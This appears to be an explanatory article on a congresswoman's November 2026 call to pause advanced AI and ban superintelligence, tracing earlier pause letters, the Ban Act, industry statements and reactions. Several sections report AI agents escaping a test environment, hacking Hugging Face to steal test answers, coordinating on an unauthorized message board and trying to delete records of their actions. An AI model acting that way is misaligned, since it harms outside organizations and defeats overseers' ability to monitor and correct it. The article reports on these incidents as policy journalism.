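# Yassamin Ansari's November 2026 call to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence

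## What did Yassamin Ansari call for?

Yassamin Ansari is a Democratic member of the United States House of Representatives from Phoenix, Arizona. On November 4, 2026, she called for a pause in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), regulation of the AI industry, and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at most intellectual tasks. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections the day before, and she wanted these measures at the top of their agenda.

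A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the AI in question. They train general-purpose models on vast amounts of text and other data, and these models can hold a conversation, write software and work through long tasks with little supervision. Some politicians and researchers fear that the companies will build a system that people can no longer correct or shut down, and they want legislation before that happens. Others think a halt would be unworkable or would cede the technology to China. Ansari's post brought that dispute into the discussion of what a Democratic Congress should do first.

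### The post

Ansari made the call in a one-sentence post on X. She wrote that the Democrats' top priority "on day 1" had to include a "pause on advanced AI development", rules for an industry she called "out of control", and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She named no bill, agency or company.

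"Out of control" in that sentence refers to the industry, and the complaint is that its companies answer to nobody. People who work on AI safety use a similar phrase, "loss of control", for a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or shut down an AI system. Ansari may well have meant both, since she had already signed a letter about AI models that broke out of their tests. But someone could favor regulating the industry because its companies are unaccountable and still think losing control of an AI system is far-fetched.

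Ansari has made no known follow-up statement explaining or expanding on the post. It is also unclear whether she has cosponsored the bill that most resembles it, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Ban Act) of Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. They announced it on September 3, 2026, and the news site Forkast noted soon afterwards that it had neither a bill number nor a list of cosponsors. Sanders unveiled the bill on September 23, as Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Ansari's demands follow the bill's main parts so closely that she probably had it in mind, though this is a guess from the wording. She also sits on the House Oversight Committee with Casar. Even if she was referring to the bill, supporting an idea on social media is a smaller commitment than cosponsoring legislation.

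### Ansari's record on AI

Ansari, who is 34, represents Arizona's 3rd congressional district, which covers most of southern, western and downtown Phoenix and part of neighboring Glendale. She worked on climate policy at the United Nations and served on the Phoenix City Council from 2021 to 2024. She was first elected to Congress in November 2024, with about 71% of the vote in a heavily Democratic district, and took her seat in January 2025. She sits on the Natural Resources Committee and the Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

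Ansari's district is in Phoenix, one of the country's fastest-growing locations for data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on April 1, 2025, transcribed in *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), she told witnesses that the area should have the nation's second-largest concentration of data centers by 2028, after northern Virginia. She cited a projection by Arizona's largest power provider that data centers will account for 55% of its power needs by 2031, and a study that estimated one data center's use of drinking water at up to 5 million gallons a day.

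Ansari responded to those figures in 2025 by seeking greater efficiency rather than a pause. She said that the United States had to lead the world in AI for security and prosperity, and that it would need to keep building data centers to do so. She asked the witnesses how the industry could use less electricity, and how it could use less water without straining the power grid. She ended by calling herself "not anti-AI or anti-data center".

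A year later her worries had widened somewhat. At a congressional roundtable on April 16, 2026, she raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and the technology's energy use and climate effects, according to *Angst and fears of ‘destruction’ followed* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Min, a fellow Democrat.

On August 10, 2026, after that summer's security incidents, Ansari and 18 other House Democrats wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson to ask for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. In the letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) describe an OpenAI model that the company was testing without internet access. The model exploited an unknown security flaw, reportedly escaped the test environment, moved around the internet undetected for days and attacked another company's systems.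 They also cite three incidents in which Anthropic's models left their tests and hacked outside organizations, and say that Anthropic took months to notice. The harms in the letter are dangerous behavior by the models and job losses. It does not mention water or electricity.

In September Ansari led a letter of her own. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that House Democrats were circulating it, and on September 17 her office announced that more than 40 House colleagues had joined her. The release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the letter as a demand that President Donald Trump lead an international effort to set global rules for AI. Seven weeks later she asked her own party for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

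Ansari's earlier and later positions are less contradictory than they look. Data centers run existing AI services as well as training new models, so a legislator can want more of them, on better terms for water and power, and still want companies to stop building stronger systems for a while. Her absence from a bill that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced in June 2026, which would place a moratorium on building data centers, is consistent with holding both views. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists nine cosponsors, including Adelita Grijalva, another Arizona Democrat, but not Ansari. This is thin evidence, since members often join a bill after its introduction or stay off it for reasons unrelated to its content. If Ansari did change her mind, the incidents of the summer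 are the most likely cause.

### A pause, regulation and a ban

Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence in one sentence, but they are separate policies that differ most in how long they last.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level, and it ends when certain conditions are met. Without such conditions, it is either symbolic or effectively a ban. Under the Ban Act, for instance, the pause would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

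Regulation has no end condition because it does not halt development. Drug companies, for example, must show a regulator that each new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and that requirement has no end date. AI regulation could take that form or a much lighter one, such as a duty to report accidents. This is the least specific of Ansari's demands, since nearly every proposal for an AI law counts as regulation of some kind.

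The ban would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would stay in force unless Congress repealed it. It depends on regulation, because somebody has to monitor what the companies are building to know when one of them is close to building superintelligence.

People can accept one of these and reject another. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and says it certainly needs an AI agency. But he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. A legislator could also take the reverse position, outlawing superintelligence but letting companies improve their models freely up to that point.

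A one-sentence post cannot settle the details of a law, and Ansari left most of them open:

- Which systems would have to stop? "Advanced" could mean the two or three strongest models in the world or several dozen.
- What counts as development? Training a new model surely does. Improving a finished one, or using it inside the company to do research on its successor, is harder to place.
- How long would the pause last, and what would end it?
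- Who would enforce it? No existing federal agency has the job of approving AI models, so Congress would have to create one or give the task to an agency with other work.
- Would the halt apply only in the United States? Sanders has asked for a global pause, and Ansari's September letter was about international rules, but she did not mention other countries in the post.
- Which bill would do any of this?

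On an ordinary reading, Ansari's pause would stop the development of new models, and people could presumably keep using existing ones. There is no bill to confirm this.

### What counts as advanced AI, and as superintelligence

Advanced AI, which the industry usually calls frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the models that companies are training to surpass them. A model can be at the frontier when it is released and well behind it a year later. No federal statute defines which models qualify.

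OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the same day that Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

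Superintelligence goes beyond that. The term implies breadth as well as strength. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a company asking one system for a new cancer drug. The system might do the chemistry better than any chemist, design the trials better than any physician, write all the software it needed and negotiate with suppliers better than any lawyer. The same system could use those abilities to build a weapon or hide its activities from the company. Supporters of a ban have these dangers in mind at least as much as the benefits.

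Superintelligence has no agreed legal definition. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offers two alternative tests. A system would count if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence more simply as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off.

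These descriptions do not cover the same machines. A system could outperform people at nearly everything and still shut down on request. The OpenAI model in the August letter escaped its makers' control for days, but the signers did not call it superintelligent. The sponsors' first test includes the word "matched", so if Brockman was right about Astra, a model already on sale comes close to meeting it, and Ansari's ban might cover much of what she would pause. She has not said which definition she means, so the scope of her third demand is as uncertain as that of her first.

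### "Super Intelligence" with capital letters

The term "superintelligence" can also confuse readers because the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI since September 29, 2026. At the White House that day, AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration's term includes spam filters and chatbots that help with homework, neither of which Ansari's proposed ban would cover.

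Readers may be able to tell "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence" by the capital letters and the space, but the two sound the same. A voter who has heard officials talk about "Super Intelligence" in schools and hospitals, and then hears that a Democrat wants to ban superintelligence, could reasonably conclude that she wants to ban AI. Someone could also mistake the Accord for an agreement about machines that surpass people, when its title refers to AI in general.

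Some people immediately read Ansari's post as broadly as possible. Elon Musk reposted it on November 5, and *民主党议员呼吁暂停研发AI，马斯克评论* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, includes a reply joking that Democrats had campaigned on fuel prices and health care and, having won, now wanted to ban all computers. Nothing suggests that the new official name caused that reaction, since this kind of mockery doesn't depend on terminology. But it does show how quickly a proposal about a few very powerful systems can be taken as one about technology in general.

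### What "day 1" means

The Congress elected on November 3 does not convene until January 2027. Until then, Republicans control both chambers of the current Congress. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the Ban Act would have to reintroduce it.

The House spends most of its first day electing a Speaker, swearing in members and adopting rules. Members can introduce bills that day, but a pause on AI could not plausibly become law so quickly, so "day 1" makes more sense as a claim that the pause should come before anything else.

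Ansari cannot set that priority. Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, committees decide what most of those bills contain, and a post on X binds none of them. She also holds a safe seat, so her support for a ban is a poor guide to how Democrats in close districts would vote. At least one colleague had already taken the opposite side. In a February opinion article, *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing innovation would let China write the rules. He, too, was writing about what Democrats should do if they won back Congress.

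## Where did the demand for a pause and a ban come from?

The pause and the ban in Ansari's post began as separate proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. AI companies kept building stronger models after both. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of their tests at OpenAI and other companies and hacked outside organizations. By September Sanders was demanding both a pause and a ban, a Senate candidate was campaigning for a pause, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that development should slow down.

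### The 2023 letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable but did not explain how to verify it. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories could not quickly agree on one.

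During the six months, the laboratories and outside experts were supposed to write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers of this first well-known call for a pause also asked politicians for new AI regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in its open letter was narrower than many people assumed. Nine days after the letter, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

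The letter drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading company announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. But in 2023 Anthropic said it would pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta said they would halt development in similar circumstances. When they announced the Ban Act, Sanders and Casar cited these promises and complained that the companies had done nothing meaningful to keep them (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

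A limit set at GPT-4 would be far too low today, since many companies now sell stronger models. Ansari's word "advanced" is vaguer, so it won't go out of date in the same way.

### The 2025 statement

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement about superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing the technology until there was both a broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

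The signers said only that nobody should lift the prohibition before both conditions hold, so meeting them would not necessarily end it. They didn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how much public support counts as strong. The prohibition could therefore last a few years or forever.

Some signers of the 2025 statement did not regard it as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Sanders later proposed a permanent ban, and Ansari called for a ban without mentioning conditions. Signers of the 2025 statement would not necessarily support either proposal.

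The list of signers was unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, are among the researchers whose work made modern AI possible. Other signers included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015. Signatures from admirals, Nobel laureates and celebrities are good evidence that the worry had spread beyond AI researchers, though they don't help much in judging whether a prohibition would work.

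### The data center bill

Sanders quoted the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement in the opening findings of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which he and Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban starting or continuing construction of AI data centers and upgrading existing ones. It would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, if they have the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI work.

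The moratorium would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject a data center.

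Even if Congress met every other condition, construction would remain illegal unless one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. The bill would also forbid exports of AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable laws.

This halt differs from the one Ansari requested. Companies could keep training stronger models in their existing data centers, and could get more out of the same chips by improving their methods. The bill would probably slow advanced AI indirectly, but it would also affect much else. For example, it would stop a new data center meant only to run existing chatbots for more customers.

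Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill to pause data center construction drew on a movement that had little to do with superintelligence. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that towns and counties in several states had been passing temporary bans on data centers since August 2025. In December, more than 200 advocacy groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, mainly because of electricity costs and climate change, and Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. When he announced the bill, he also warned that AI could soon surpass human intelligence and escape control. The bill therefore appealed to people worried about electricity costs as well as those worried about human survival. Noor still considered it highly unlikely to pass the Senate.

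### Anthropic asks for the option to pause

Until June 2026, most of the pressure for a pause came from outside the leading AI companies. On June 4, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development.

The company's reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems in May. If that trend continued, models might eventually design their own successors with little human involvement. Small flaws in a model's behavior could then grow from one generation to the next, until people could no longer understand or control the models.

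Anthropic expected to slow down or pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its executives argued that one company could pause immediately but would accomplish little, because a competitor would take the lead. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They would also have to detect cheating, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

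Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had taken a similar position earlier in the year, saying he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. That promise is easy to make because nobody has built the verification system that would test it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that others doubted the premise that AI would soon improve itself.

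By July 28, 1,134 employees of the AI companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 867 of them by name and the rest anonymously, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

### The summer incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the escape described in the August letter that Ansari signed. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with their usual safeguards relaxed. The models apparently attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

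Early accounts described one or two agents, but in late August METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation that found many more. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorized. Some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders and Casar.

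The direct damage was small. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The National (2026), and its chief executive praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation and repairs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", deactivated the unreleased model involved, tightened its controls on internet access and paused parts of its frontier development. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents, including the three Anthropic cases in the same letter. Two lawmakers responded with a bill that would require companies to maintain a way to slow down or switch off their strongest models, Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported.

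Many security specialists thought OpenAI was blaming its models for its own carelessness. The consultant Davi Ottenheimer told WIRED that the company's mistakes were "dead simple", and other sources told the magazine that OpenAI had neglected basic security practices. Kyle Ryan, of the security startup Pensar, called the breach "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense" in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. The techniques were old, and the attack was noisy enough that defenders could have stopped it. Ryan was impressed, though, that the agent had carried out 17,600 actions in four and a half days without a break. Experts told The Verge that nothing in the attack required superhuman ability, and the site raised the possibility of hype, since AI companies had spent months advertising how dangerous their models were. The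 hacking was also hardly surprising, because OpenAI had instructed the model to behave like a hacker.

The critics have a strong case about the escape, since a properly secured test would probably have contained these models. Their case is weaker on what the agents did afterwards. OpenAI had asked for hacking inside a test, but the agents attacked an unrelated company, cheated and tried to hide what they had done. Ryan and The Verge's experts also appear to have been commenting on the incident as first reported, before METR described hundreds of agents working together. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people were willing to face the implications of the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack on their own.

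The two diagnoses lead to different laws. If poor security was the problem, Congress could require better security and make companies pay for the harm they cause, without stopping anyone from training a new model. If the models themselves are becoming too hard to control, better security may only delay the problem. But someone who blames the company can still want a pause, because a company that can't secure a test of its current models is a poor candidate to build much stronger ones. Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that companies should slow down, or pause until they had their security and safety in order, but he doubted that they would do so unless the law held them liable.

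### September 2026

Sanders urged a pause on AI development in August. On September 3 he added a call for a ban, writing on X that the country needed an immediate "PAUSE on advanced AI development" and a permanent "BAN on superintelligence". He and Casar announced the Ban Act the same day. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Over the next few days, several people inside the AI companies issued their own warnings, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) collected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on September 6 that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He accused Anthropic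 and OpenAI of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, a personal judgment that no experiment can confirm.

On September 9, Abdul El-Sayed, an epidemiologist and Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, responded to Coxon's resignation with a video in which he described reading the announcement and called for a pause in advanced AI development. In July his campaign had published a plan for a federal AI regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He now said the plan did not go far enough, according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). He argued that the country could not let a race against China, or among companies, produce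 systems that escape human control.

El-Sayed's shift from regulation to a pause in two months is the clearest example of the summer's events changing a Democrat's position. It also brought the call for a pause into a competitive campaign, whereas Ansari holds a safe seat. Common Dreams did not report El-Sayed asking for a ban on superintelligence.

Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked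 computers. He answered part of the security critics' argument by accepting that the attack had done little harm and explaining that he was worried about what the same behavior would do in a stronger model.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
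2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because certain kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei had not supported the 2023 letter's idea but had since changed his mind. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so extra time would have taught researchers little about controlling models that could. He compared studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models were an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly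 reduce the danger.

In his essay, Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. News reports described the essay as a call for a slowdown, and some readers may have taken it as an endorsement of a pause, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company following his plan could keep training stronger models, which Ansari's pause would presumably forbid.

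Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier", and that the subject had dominated recent discussions at his company. He said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators on similar terms (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk also agreed. The leaders of competing companies had rarely agreed so closely on the issue, but a public post commits a company to very little. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wants stricter AI laws, pointed out that technology companies often say one thing in public while their lobbyists work for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

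The Trump administration was not persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on September 8 that the United States could not pause because China would not.

Sanders used the moment to repeat his demands. On September 13 the Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'* (2026) reported that he wanted world leaders to negotiate a halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. That week he appeared with Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly, where both called for stronger oversight of AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). A pause now had the support of two of the Senate's best-known progressives, although neither leads the party there.

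### How much of Ansari's post was new?

Very little of the post's content was new, and some of its wording had been used before. Sanders had used the exact phrase "pause on advanced AI development" on September 3, and had paired it with a ban on superintelligence in the same sentence. The demand for regulation goes back at least to the 2023 letter, whose signers also described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". Ansari may have taken the wording directly from Sanders, but by November these phrases were common enough that she could have picked them up almost anywhere.

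When Sanders unveiled the Ban Act on September 23, progressives in Congress also saw the issue as a top priority for Congress and for possible Democratic presidential candidates, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Sanders said candidates had to start talking about it immediately.

Ansari left out much of what the earlier proposals contained. She did not mention the scientific consensus and public support that the 2025 signers had set as conditions for lifting a prohibition, or the international verification that Anthropic considered essential. She also did not mention jobs, electricity bills or local consent, all of which were in the March bill, even though data centers were the part of the AI debate she knew best from her own district.

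Ansari's main addition was the timing. Sanders had pressed candidates during a campaign, while Republicans still controlled what reached the floor. Ansari was writing to a party that had just won both chambers and had about two months to decide how to use its majorities.

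## How did Elon Musk, the industry and the markets respond?

Elon Musk replied to Ansari's post on November 5, 2026, with a short remark that could have been mockery or something milder. No AI company is known to have replied. Technology shares fell steeply the same day and some people blamed Ansari, but analysts pointed to fears about data center construction and to financial worries that had begun weeks before the election.

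### "It's a Brave New World"

Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, reposted Ansari's call with a comment. 凤凰网 printed it in Chinese, and it translates as "It's a Brave New World". He did not say whether he supported or opposed her.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a technologically advanced society whose rulers keep order and deny people freedom through conditioning, drugs and manufactured happiness. People also use the title, often ironically, for any strange new situation.

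Musk may well have been mocking Ansari. The rulers in Huxley's novel suppress scientific research that could upset their orderly society, so the title would suit someone who thinks Democrats want to do the same to AI. 凤凰网 mentioned mockery as one possibility, but also suggested that Musk was lamenting how central AI had become to American political fights. He had campaigned for Republicans on X and had reportedly deleted those posts overnight, so the change in politics was presumably on his mind. He could also have been expressing resignation about AI itself, since the novel warns about technology as much as about government.

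The comment is too short to show which of these he meant. His record doesn't show it either, because he has argued both for slowing AI down and for building it faster.

### Musk's record on slowing AI

Afifi-Sabet's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (2026) takes its title from Musk's best-known warning about AI, which he made in 2014. He signed the March 2023 pause letter, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. Three months later he said he had never expected the laboratories to agree, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (2023). That same year he founded xAI, which makes Grok and competes with the laboratories he had asked to pause. He risked little by signing a letter he expected to fail, though people often sign such letters sincerely.

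When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk called it the smartest AI in the world. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said he found such an intelligence unnerving and asked whether it would be "bad or good for humanity".

By July 2026 Musk sounded resigned. He told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he still worried about AI and robots but had become more optimistic. All roads seemed to lead to faster AI, he said, and people could either be sad about that or "join the club". He recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), so his remarks were not a reaction to that disclosure.

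The attack did not make him want to slow down, at least at first. In August he told the staff of Cursor, an AI coding software company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026) objected in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that if nobody will be able to control the technology, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. The article is hostile, but the objection is fair. Musk could have answered that the first company gets to shape what the system values, even if nobody can steer it afterwards, but he apparently did not.

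Within weeks Musk was endorsing a slowdown. When Amodei published his essay in September, Musk responded "Dario is right", as Gupta reported. Two days after the essay, he said on a podcast that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point" and that people should believe the many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, both competitors of his, who call their own models very dangerous. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, described Amodei's proposals as relatively toothless, which would mean Musk had not endorsed anything very demanding. Legum also saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

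Musk has called AI dangerous for more than a decade, but he has changed his position mainly on whether anyone can slow it down. Someone could consistently think that every company should slow down together and that, until they do, it is better to be ahead. Musk could also agree with Amodei without agreeing with Ansari, since Amodei had not proposed a pause.

### Would a pause help or hurt Musk's companies?

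One X user attributed Musk's attitude to Grok losing to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, writing that Musk wanted to stop the race and send everyone back to the starting line.

A pause would help Musk in that way only if the law let SpaceX catch up. If Congress prohibited training any model stronger than the best one already on sale, the leading companies would have to stop, while SpaceX could keep improving Grok until it matched that model. But if Congress froze every company's models as they were, Grok would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted.

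Musk and his shareholders also have a lot to lose. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor looks like a better investment if AI keeps improving at writing software. Tesla and SpaceX shares were each down 10% during trading on November 5, according to CNBC's live report, *Nasdaq plummets into correction territory, Dow slides more than 1,000 points* (Conlon, Leask and colleagues, 2026).

A Democratic Congress could also investigate Musk over matters unrelated to superintelligence. In July Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, demanded documents about the effects of xAI's data centers on health and the environment (The News International's *US Democrat calls on musk over xAI data center pollution concerns*, 2026). A committee's top Democrat usually becomes its chair when the party wins the House, and as chair Pallone could seek a subpoena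 for any documents Musk had not handed over. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue and gives Musk, SpaceX and Starlink their own category.

### Other reactions to the post

Most of the replies that 凤凰网 reproduced were hostile to Ansari. Several were just insults, and one user said a pause was impossible. Another called it perhaps the stupidest idea ever, because other countries would pull far ahead if the United States stopped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised a less crude form of this objection in September.

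Some users attacked Musk instead. One asked what could be braver than deleting most of his political posts within 48 hours. Another said he had no position on AI because he had no principles. A few replies picked by one news site are poor evidence of public opinion, especially since Musk's repost presumably brought many of his followers to the discussion.

Ansari's post has drawn no known public reply from her Democratic colleagues, Republican officials, AI companies or the groups that campaign on AI. They may have seen little reason to answer a single sentence that named no bill.

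On November 30 the commentator Wajahat Ali interviewed Ansari for his newsletter in *How Can Dems Take on the AI Broligarchy and Fight for Affordability?* (Ali, 2026). He introduced her sympathetically as someone who considers AI a dangerous technology that people must understand before companies release it, but his introduction did not mention the pause or the ban.

People in and around the industry argued about pausing AI that month, though not in reply to Ansari. At a New York Times DealBook panel, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

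Amodei then wrote in a second essay, on November 30, that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

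These statements are the best available evidence of how the field would respond to Ansari's proposal. Some safety researchers would welcome a pause, while the chief executive who has campaigned hardest for a slowdown would oppose it.

### The fall in technology shares

Most shares rose on November 4, the day Ansari posted. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, rose 3%, its best post-midterm gain in 44 years, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Oil prices had fallen by more than 8%, and investors seemed to hope that divided government would bring steadier policy. But shares in some companies that depend on data centers were already falling. Vistra, which generates electricity, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, lost 13%.

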